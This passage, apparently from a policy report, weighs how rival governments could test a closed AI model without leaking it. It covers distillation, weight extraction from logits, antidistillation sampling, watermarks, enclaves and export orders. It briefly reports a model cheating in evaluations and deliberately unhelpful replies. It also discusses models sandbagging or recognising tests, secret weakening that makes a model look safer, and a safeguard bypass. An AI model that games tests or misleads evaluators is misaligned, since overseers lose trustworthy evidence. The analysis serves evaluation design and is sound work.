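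The mathematics of LoRA suggests that the comparison could reveal more than that. The original model's logits vary in as many independent directions as its hidden dimension d. If the service adds a correction of rank r to the last layer, the logits of the copy can also vary in up to r new directions. A tester who combined logits from both would count

d + r

large singular values. For a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a correction of rank 32, the count would be 8,224. This would require far more detailed outputs than customers normally receive, and it would fail if the service applied its corrections only to deeper layers. Even if it worked, a rival would gain little from learning one setting of a standard training method.

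### How far is this from having the weights?

A tester with fine-tuning access depends on the host developer for every training run and every reply. The developer can limit the number of examples, choose the training method and delete the fine-tuned copy after the test. It can also keep its output filters running on that copy, as Google did with Gemini. For many of the famous books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the service returned an empty reply and a notice that the model had been reciting. The notice still leaked some information, including the book's title and the position of the passage. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of the books to check against, but a match with those copies doesn't show that the model trained on them.

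Someone who holds the weights faces none of these limits, while a visiting team leaves with only the fine-tuned copy's replies and the record of its training.

### What the tester gives away

The host developer can learn more from an uploaded training file than from ordinary test prompts. A prompt asking the model to break into a simulated hospital network shows what the tester is worried about, while a training example also contains the solution. Several hundred examples would show which software the tester's experts have studied, which techniques they know and perhaps which ones they don't. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI screened the files uploaded to an experimental GPT-4 fine-tuning service, so a developer may already have systems that inspect every example.

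Bucknall and colleagues' concern about sharing elicitation techniques applies more strongly here, because a good fine-tuning set is an elicitation technique that a developer can use immediately. A tester who also uploads validation examples gives the developer a way to measure progress.

Testers could reduce this risk by training on published exercises, as Zhuo and colleagues did with challenges from a public archive. But a government that wants to know whether the model could exploit a flaw that only its own experts know about would have to put that knowledge in the training file. The fine-tuned model, which might be better at hacking than anything the company had built itself, would also remain on the company's servers.

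## Can answers be made harder to train on without spoiling the test?

Testers receive text whether they query the original model or a fine-tuned copy. The host developer can alter that text before it leaves the company's servers so that a student model trained on it learns less. Companies already do this to the answers their customers receive. In an evaluation, though, testers score the same text, so an alteration that weakens the student may also change the score.

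### Summaries instead of reasoning traces

The most common protection is to hide the reasoning trace, which is more useful for training a student model than a finished answer is. The model still reasons in full, but another model summarizes the trace, and the service returns that summary with the complete final answer.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much protection comes from showing summaries instead of full reasoning traces. They started with an open teacher model, whose full traces they could read. One student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on those traces. Another trained on approximate traces that a weak model had reconstructed from summaries. The second student did worse at first, but after both went through reinforcement learning, the gap on harder mathematics problems nearly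 disappeared. Both also beat a student that had skipped distillation. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers had extracted full traces from both for comparison.

This is probably because reinforcement learning needs only occasional successes. If a student solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success 1.6% of the time, and the student learns nothing from the other groups. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, more than half the groups contain a success. A rough reconstruction of the teacher's reasoning may be enough for that first improvement, and reinforcement learning then makes the student reliable. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics and small students, so the effect could be different for a frontier model learning to hack.

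OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a study of programming and defensive cybersecurity that trained copies of the same student on either exact traces or what customers normally see, which includes summaries. According to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with exact traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it led only at the highest computing power tested and fell behind when both students had less. OpenAI still concludes that hiding traces may limit the transfer of hacking skills. This is a company's internal study, but like the academic one, it suggests that hiding traces protects less once the rival continues training.

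Summaries also fail if an attacker can make the model reveal the original trace. OpenAI reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims that new methods have reduced the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. These company figures measure how much reasoning leaks, not how much a student learns, and the students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments learned about as much without the leaked traces.

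Blocking such attacks can also block legitimate work. Anthropic says its system has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applied to each request, the system could wrongly block up to 250 of the 250,000 requests in the illustrative evaluation. The number could be higher because testers who ask a model to explain its reasoning resemble distillers more than ordinary customers do.

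A summary of the model's reasoning should leave most ability scores intact, since the model still reasons in full before it answers. But it makes honesty much harder to judge, because it may leave out a remark that the task looks like a test, or a plan to give a wrong answer on purpose. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) warns that summarising can also introduce false statements and obscure key steps.

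Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks a model's reasoning may be a richer sign of trouble than its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor this reasoning a core research goal. It also found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning. A tester who saw only summaries couldn't investigate this, because they couldn't tell whether the model or the summariser had left something out.

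### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, leaves the trace visible but changes how the service chooses each token. It favours tokens that seem plausible but would make a student worse at some task. The host developer doesn't have the rival's student, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. If zᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token becomes

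pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T + λdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + λdⱼ)

Here dᵢ estimates how much a small training step on token i would increase the stand-in's loss on the task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling.

The developer can estimate dᵢ with the gradients described in the previous section. Let θ be the stand-in's weights and g the gradient of its loss on the task. Moving the weights a tiny distance ε in that direction gives a slightly worse model. The developer then compares the probability q that each version gives the token:

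dᵢ ≈ [ln q(i; θ + εg) − ln q(i; θ)] / ε

A token gets a bonus if the worse version gives it a higher probability than the original does, because training on that token would make the student worse in the same way.

The bonus changes the teacher's answers too. In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, "yes" has a probability of 84% and "no" has 11%. A bonus of 1 for "no" lowers "yes" to 71% and raises "no" to 26%, so the teacher gives the wrong reply more than twice as often.

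In the first tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method reduced a student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the teacher's by 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, repeated the experiment with the same models and 5,231 problems but assumed a slightly more careful rival. A simple clean-up of the saved text recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without any extra queries. When the rival could also send twice as many queries, the student was almost as accurate as one taught by an unprotected teacher at the three weakest of the five settings tested.

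Libon and colleagues point out that honest users of a weakened teacher also have to ask again when they get a wrong answer. Blocking repeated questions would therefore hurt those users too. Government testers would still get repeated answers, since the illustrative evaluation includes ten attempts at every task.

Reinforcement learning removed most of the remaining protection in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments. The three settings they tested lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%, and all three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students taught at the two weaker settings performed almost as well as one taught by an unaltered teacher. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but it also made the teacher useless to honest customers and testers.

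*The Distillation Game* (Allouah and Koyejo, 2026) found that students recovered substantially more ability than the usual tests had suggested when they gave more weight to the most valuable examples. The paper also proposes a protection that needs less computation and better preserves the quality of the reasoning. It combines the teacher with a stand-in student while generating each answer. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

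The teacher's accuracy can understate how much the protection damages its answers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes cases in which antidistillation sampling spoiled the reasoning but left the final answer correct. Some traces switched to another language although the question was in English. A test that counts correct answers would miss this damage, and a tester who read the traces might blame the model for faults the protection introduced.

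### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A developer can avoid damaging the final answer by waiting until the model has finished, then having another model rewrite the reasoning trace so that it still reads well but is poor training data. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this reduced the accuracy of student models by up to 61.3%, a larger reduction than the comparison methods achieved.

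That figure is the best case and applies to student models that stop training after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a protection after further reinforcement learning. Two other protections lost most of their effect after that extra training, so the 61.3% probably overstates how much rewriting would affect a serious competitor.

Other versions change less of the text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* builds on research showing that a few sentences in a trace matter far more to the reasoning than the rest, and students trained on its altered traces did worse. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) instead corrupts the style of the traces. A paraphrasing program from 2023 reworded and reordered the sentences but did not remove the effect on students, but a rival government could use a much stronger language model to clean up the text. The NSA, CISA and FBI say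 the Chinese companies already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect countermeasures.

Rewriting works less well on long hacking attempts. The service can reword the model's explanations, but the attack may fail if it changes the commands, so a rival would still get a working sequence of commands and the computer's responses. The service would also have to keep the original record for the model to read, because the altered text could affect the model's next step.

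A rewritten trace can be worse than a summary for a tester studying the model's reasoning, because it looks like the model's own words, whereas a summary is obviously incomplete. If the trace contains a faulty step followed by the right answer, the tester may conclude that the model guessed or hid its real reasoning.

### Proving afterwards that a student copied

A watermark can help a developer prove later that someone trained on its model's answers, though it doesn't prevent the training. Proof matters more against a treaty partner than against a company behind thousands of false accounts, because only the partner has made an agreement and could lose access or face other penalties for breaking it.

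In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new split after each token. The service adds a small bonus to the logits of the green tokens, so more than half of the tokens in the text are green, though a reader notices nothing unusual. A student that trains on enough of this text should pick up a weaker form of the same bias, because it is trained to make the teacher's choices more probable.

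To check a suspected student, the developer collects n tokens of its text and counts the number of green ones, G. Without a watermark, about half should be green, and the test statistic is

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

If 52% of the student's tokens are green, 10,000 tokens give a z of 4, which chance would produce about once in 30,000 tests. If the watermarked answers were only a small part of the training data, the share might be 50.1%, and the developer would need 4 million tokens for the same result. The developer would also have to run the test with other random keys, since a student may favour green tokens for unrelated reasons. The test needs only text from the student, so it works even if the rival keeps its model closed.

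A determined rival could remove much of the evidence before training. Javaheri and colleagues note that methods based on subtle patterns in text often fail when someone rephrases it, as research on watermarks has shown. Rewording the explanations in 5,000 transcripts would be easy for a government with its own language model. Commands and code are harder to reword, but they also leave less room for a watermark because a different token may break the program. The trace-rewriting method described above can also place a watermark in the reasoning, though rewording could weaken that watermark too.

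Some uses of the answers would leave almost no watermark in the student. If the rival used the closed model only to grade its student's attempts, the student would train on its own text and the closed model's scores. The rival's hacking experts could also read the transcripts and apply what they learned without training a model.

Even a clear match might not settle a dispute between governments. If the developer used the same key for ordinary customers, the student could have learned the pattern from answers posted online. Using a separate key for each test would rule this out. The developer could give a neutral body a sealed copy of the key before the test, to show that it had not searched for a matching key afterwards. A match would then show that the student had trained on text from that test, but not whether the testers had shared the text or had it stolen.

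How much the watermark distorts the test depends on the size of its bonus. A bonus of 1 would distort answers as much as in the antidistillation example, while a much smaller one would probably change ordinary scores very little. The watermark would distort estimates of rare behaviour more than ordinary scores, as would noise in the logits. Testers who knew the key could correct for this, but they could also remove the watermark.

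### The advice to alter answers secretly

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend in their September advisory that American companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, companies can vary their answers, limit how deeply the model reasons, reach correct answers by different routes or make the style inconsistent. They can also send a suspect's requests to a less capable model without telling the suspect. They can add controlled noise to the outputs too, though stronger noise can make the model less accurate.

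Some customers may already receive altered answers. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 hides its reasoning and is deliberately unhelpful when it faces a distillation attempt. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the service silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions.

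The agencies recommend that companies tell AI safety researchers and third-party evaluators when a model changes, but not suspected distillers. A Chinese government tester would be a third-party evaluator, and an American company might also suspect it of distillation, so the two recommendations could conflict.

### What a secret change does to a joint test

As calculated earlier, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error in about 37% of attempts. Suppose the steps make up a simulated attack, and the host developer secretly sends 30 of them to a weaker model that gets each one right 95% of the time. The success rate becomes

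0.99⁷⁰ × 0.95³⁰ ≈ 11%

The tester would report that the model succeeds about one time in nine, even though the version on sale succeeds more than one time in three. If the two governments used that result to decide which safeguards the model needed, they would underestimate the danger. A developer that wanted its model to look safer could make the same change and call it protection against distillation.

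Even a developer that altered nothing would have trouble proving that, because American agencies have publicly recommended secret changes. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can carry out a certain attack, and that an unaltered test misses the ability 5% of the time. If the model fails the test, the tester's estimate that it has the ability falls from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose the tester sees a one-in-three chance of secret alteration, and that an altered test would miss the ability 60% of the time. The overall miss rate rises to 23%, so the same failure lowers the estimate only to 19%.

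If a weakened model still breaks into the simulated network, that is convincing evidence that it can. Suspicion that a model was weakened therefore does the most damage to results that suggest it is safe, which are the ones a host developer would most want a rival government to believe.

### Would disclosure be enough?

If the developer announces the alteration, the tester can at least choose measurements that it doesn't affect. The table gives the likely damage to each kind of measurement, inferred from how the alterations work.

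| Alteration | Ability | Honesty | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised traces | Little damage | Signs of deception may disappear | Only an outline remains |
| Antidistillation sampling | Understated | Added errors may look deliberate | Includes steps the model would not normally choose |
| Rewritten traces | Little damage | Remarks may not be the model's own | No longer a true record |
| Watermark | Little damage, except for rare behaviour | Little damage | Still readable |
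| Limited reasoning depth | Understated, especially on hard tasks | Fewer remarks to examine | Less than the model would normally write |
| Weaker model | Describes the wrong model | Describes the wrong model | Describes the wrong model |

Telling the testers that they are seeing summaries works well if the governments want to know only whether the model can carry out an attack. If they also want to know whether the model recognised the test or failed on purpose, disclosure doesn't restore the evidence missing from the summaries.

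With antidistillation sampling, the tester could treat its score as a minimum. Correcting the score is harder. If the developer says that the alteration reduces performance by 20%, the tester could infer a true success rate of 70% from a measured rate of 56%. But the developer may have measured that loss on mathematics, and the loss on hacking could be very different. To correct the score, the tester would need unaltered answers to at least some of the same tasks.

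The two sides could pick 50 of the 500 tasks at random and run them without the alteration. The rival would then get unaltered transcripts for a tenth of the tasks. If the model solved 70% of those tasks in one attempt each, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points, so the check would detect a large loss of performance but not a small one. The developer would also have to give up control over which tasks were picked, or the tester could suspect it of altering the harder ones.

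The rival also learns from disclosure what to remove before training. This probably does little harm to antidistillation sampling, since Libon and colleagues' clean-up needed no knowledge of how the protection worked. Disclosure weakens a watermark more, because a rival that knows about it has a reason to reword every transcript, and rewording is the step most likely to destroy the proof.

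## Which access rules limit the leak, and what do they cost the evaluation?

A host developer can restrict the testers' access without altering the model's answers. It could set a quota on remote queries, supervise the test on its own premises, return only scores, run the test in a secure enclave or limit it to agreed subjects. Two governments could also combine several of these rules.

### Remote queries under a quota

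A quota is the access rule closest to ordinary customer access. The testers work from home, send their own prompts and keep the replies, but their account has a limit on requests, tokens or days of use.

Allies have tested models under a time limit. The American and British AI safety institutes, since renamed CAISI and the AI Security Institute, had a limited period of access to a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. They had similar access to o1 before its release that December, according to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Although the Claude test was called joint, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Rivals could also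 share results without giving each other accounts, but each would have to trust the other's report.

A quota works best against extraction that takes many queries. Even a generous quota rules out NightVision, which needs billions of requests to estimate a model's width. But getting a model to reproduce a book, or finding its width from full logits, takes so few queries that almost any useful quota would allow it.

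The effect on distillation depends on what the testers cut to stay within the quota. If they make two attempts at each task instead of ten, they still get about two successful transcripts from a task the model completes 95% of the time, as many as Zhuo and colleagues kept for each hacking challenge. On a task it completes only 10% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 65% to 19%. The rival therefore loses little training data from the tasks the model does well, but the testers miss more of the abilities it shows only rarely. Cutting the number of tasks reduces the training data more reliably, but leaves parts of the subject untested.

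The host developer can also read every question. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked benchmark questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods are particularly bad at protecting evaluators' secrets.

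A remote tester can't tell which model is answering. Trask and colleagues mention that a leading laboratory tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, and then published the top scorer.

### Testing on the developer's premises

The testers could work on the developer's machines in a supervised room at its offices. They would leave their phones and laptops outside, and the developer would keep the transcripts and check any notes before the testers left. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes secure rooms of this kind for auditors who need to look inside a model. It gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities.

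Keeping the transcripts on site prevents large-scale distillation, because nobody can memorise 250 million tokens. But testers could still remember short secrets, such as a hidden dimension of 8,192 that they had calculated from logits. They could also remember that the model had recited part of a particular database, or how it had broken into a simulated network.

The developer still sees the questions and might overhear the testers discussing them. The testers can't use their own computers, and they can't recheck a transcript if another expert later doubts a grade. They could at least take home a hash of each transcript, which is a short string calculated from the file that changes completely if even one character of the file does. If the developer presented the transcript in a later dispute, the testers could use the hash to check whether anyone had altered it.

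Supervised visits are also slow to arrange. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will require simpler bureaucratic procedures and infrastructure that scales.

### Returning only scores

The developer could run the tester's questions itself and return only the results. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which auditors receive a mock model, develop their test on it and then submit the test to run on the real model.

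If the developer marks each of the 5,000 attempts in the illustrative evaluation as a pass or a fail, the results contain at most 5,000 bits, which is about as much as 100 words of plain text and too little to train a useful student model.

Scores can still reveal facts about the model. Li's method of estimating a model's size, for example, needs only the model's score on factual questions. If the model passes a test of continuing a passage from a scientific archive, that suggests the archive was in its training data. A dishonest tester could even hide text in the scores, since a number with 15 decimal places can hold about six characters of the model's answer. The developer would therefore have to inspect the scoring program or round its results.

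This protection greatly weakens the evaluation, because the tester reveals its questions and never sees an answer. It can't tell whether the model failed a task, refused it or ran into a broken tool. It would also count cheating as success, whereas METR could discard GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the questions can change a model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The tester also can't be sure that the developer ran the test.

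### How a secure enclave keeps both sides' secrets

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read the data inside. Trask and colleagues use one for "double-blind" evaluations, in which the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. Before either side sends its secrets, it needs proof of what the enclave's software will do with them. The enclave provides this through attestation:

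1. During manufacture, the chipmaker burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to make digital signatures. The chipmaker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware to the evaluation program.
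4. The tester sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and all the hashes. The random number proves that the report is new.
5. The tester builds the same software from its published source code, computes the hashes and compares them with the report. The developer makes its own check.
6. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, both through encrypted connections. Each side approves the code before it runs.
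7. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side the agreement names, and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues let the developer hide parts of the code that runs its model if those parts use only functions from an approved list, such as addition and multiplication, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The scheme also assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker won't work together against a user.

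An enclave does not automatically protect the model's answers. In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, staff at AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, decrypted and assessed the model's answers. Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Under the same arrangement, a rival's testers could ask for training data or have the model recite books without the developer noticing. Ordinary query access already keeps the weights on the developer's servers, so this version of the enclave would mainly benefit the testers.

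The two sides could instead approve code that limits the number of requests and releases only scores. The testers would not get the transcripts, but they would keep their questions secret.

### What the enclave pilots achieved

OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, ran a first pilot with AISI and Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the pilot used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, of which moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. The outside researcher could see the model's full architecture.

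The pilot published in August 2026 protected real secrets. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that for sensitive outside tests, either the tester used to have to hand over the questions or the developer had to hand over the model's weights.

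Trask and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. AVERI could not check all of Google's code, and it accepted the test knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly from its source code, so part of step 5 was missing. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own services also signed and verified the attestation report. A Chinese government laboratory probably wouldn't accept that arrangement from an American host developer. Even with a neutral verifier, it would have to trust Intel and Nvidia, the American companies that designed the chips.

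The 2026 pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip. Frontier models need many connected chips, and the 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of communication between chips could leak information about a model. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as future work.

They also report no check that Google's customers receive the model AVERI tested. A hash of the weights could identify the tested model, but the developer would still have to prove that its public service uses the same weights. The developer could do that by running the public service in enclaves too.

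American testers may get more experience with the method. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations that protect both AI developers and the owners of test data.

### Agreed subjects and the Open Skies precedent

The two governments could also limit what the testers may ask about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing for false or biased content, and testing models in several languages, which benefits from experts in different countries. They mention a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that used two testing programs, one British and one Singaporean. Sharing such programs reveals much less than sharing an account. However, China was not a founding member of the network, so its exercises provide little evidence about how rivals would cooperate.

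Within the agreed subjects, testers can read complete answers and ask follow-up questions. The rival still gets transcripts, but they are less valuable than transcripts of successful attacks. They may still be harmful if Anthropic is right that dangerous abilities can transfer through answers on other subjects. Subject limits don't stop anyone with full logits from finding the model's width. To enforce the limits, the developer has to read the questions or have a program inside an enclave check them.

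A list that excludes hacking would prevent the testers from running the test they came for, on the hospital's network. A narrower rule could allow attacks on an artificial network but not on real software, so that no transcript would reveal a flaw that someone could exploit elsewhere.

The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for observation that both sides deliberately limit. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before a flight to confirm that it is unarmed and carries only the agreed sensors. The observed country may also supply the aircraft. A camera with a fixed resolution might show that tanks have left a base but not how they are built. In an AI test, approving the test code would be like inspecting the aircraft, and returning only scores would be like limiting the camera's resolution.

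The comparison with the Open Skies Treaty is much weaker for tests that release full answers. Limiting a camera's resolution limits the detail in every photograph, but limiting the subjects testers can ask about doesn't ensure that no answer will describe an unknown software flaw. A few hundred transcripts can also help train a model far more than a photograph of an airbase helps an observer build one. And an aircraft flies over the real territory, while a remote tester sees only the model that the developer has connected to the account. The treaty's own history is not entirely encouraging either, since the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

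The table compares the arrangements, assuming the service returns text without logits or logprobs. The enclave has two rows because its protection depends on what it releases.

| Arrangement | Abilities exposed | Architecture exposed | Training data exposed | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries under a quota | Transcripts up to the quota | Rough size | Recited passages | Secrecy of questions; follow-up after the quota runs out |
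| Developer's premises | What testers remember | Rough size | What testers remember of recited passages | Secrecy of questions; own tools; later study of transcripts |
| Scores only | Almost nothing beyond the results | Rough size, if the test includes factual questions | Whether the model can recite chosen passages | Secrecy of questions; sight of the answers; most follow-up |
| Enclave that releases answers | Transcripts, without the developer's monitoring | Rough size | Recited passages | Little, if the tester trusts the hardware and its verification |
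| Enclave that releases scores | Same as scores only | Same as scores only | Same as scores only | Sight of the answers; most follow-up |
| Agreed subjects | Transcripts on those subjects | Rough size, if the list allows factual questions | Passages on those subjects | Secrecy of questions; all excluded subjects |

None of these arrangements proves by itself that the tested model is the one customers use.

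### Do testers need to look inside the model?

All five arrangements can work without showing testers the model's internal calculations. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more access than this. Queries can reveal a dangerous flaw in a model, but they can't prove that it has none, because nobody can try every possible input.

One example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. With queries alone, testers can only collect cases in which the model treats conservative and liberal users alike. If a program couldn't predict a user's politics from the model's internal numbers, that would be stronger evidence that the model will treat both groups alike in untested cases. Testers might use the same approach to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

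Those internal numbers can give away the weights, however, as Casper and colleagues warn. In the toy model used earlier to explain the attack on the last layer, someone who saw only logits could recover W only up to an unknown transformation. Suppose the testers also see the hidden vectors for prompts A and B, which were (1, 2) and (3, 1). The logits for "yes" were 1 and 3, so the two weights in its row must satisfy

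w₁ + 2w₂ = 1  and  3w₁ + w₂ = 3

The only solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which is the true row. For a real layer with 8,192 inputs, about 8,192 independent examples would be enough. The same calculation works deeper in the model wherever testers can read both the numbers that are multiplied by a table of weights and the results. Full access to a model's internal numbers could therefore be almost as risky as handing over the weights.

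Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. If the auditors work for a rival government, the developer could return only the final result, such as how often a program guessed the user's politics correctly. Some of the deeper work doesn't require the closed model. For several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers developed the attack on open models and then tried it on the closed ones.

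They also argue that confidentiality rules and legal penalties could make auditors no riskier than a developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. The comparison is reasonable for an auditing firm that a court can punish, but much weaker for testers whose own government may want the information and could protect them from penalties.

The argument for giving a rival less access depends on that difference. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial. It argued that those countries' governments can compel firms to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that access can speed up rival AI development through distillation, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic was writing about customers,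 but its argument applies even more directly to a government laboratory.

Rivals also have less reason to report what they find. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its experts working with model developers to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. A rival's experts might keep a way around the safeguards secret and use it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, notes that it carries less risk than deeper access, and leaves open when auditors need more. Query access is a sensible starting point for rivals. If the model breaks into a simulated hospital network, the testers have shown the danger without inspecting its internals. If it fails, the governments have to decide whether stronger evidence of safety is worth the risk of deeper access.

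### Legal limits on foreign access

American law could prevent a visit under any of these arrangements. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

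Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so holding the test in a supervised room in California would not avoid such an order. National Law Review warns that indirect use, such as through software that passes requests to the model, may also count. Even a test that returned only scores might therefore need permission, because the developer would be running a foreign government's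 questions.

An order like this could also stop allies from testing models. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, and Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for British testers.

The government could still allow a visit. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites an Axios report that the order would require Anthropic to get a licence to export the models or transfer them within the United States. Officials could grant a licence for a joint test, with a quota or a list of subjects as a condition.

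The order to suspend Fable reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown that evening. Fable was on sale again by September, but a similar order could cut off testers just as suddenly in the middle of a two-week evaluation.
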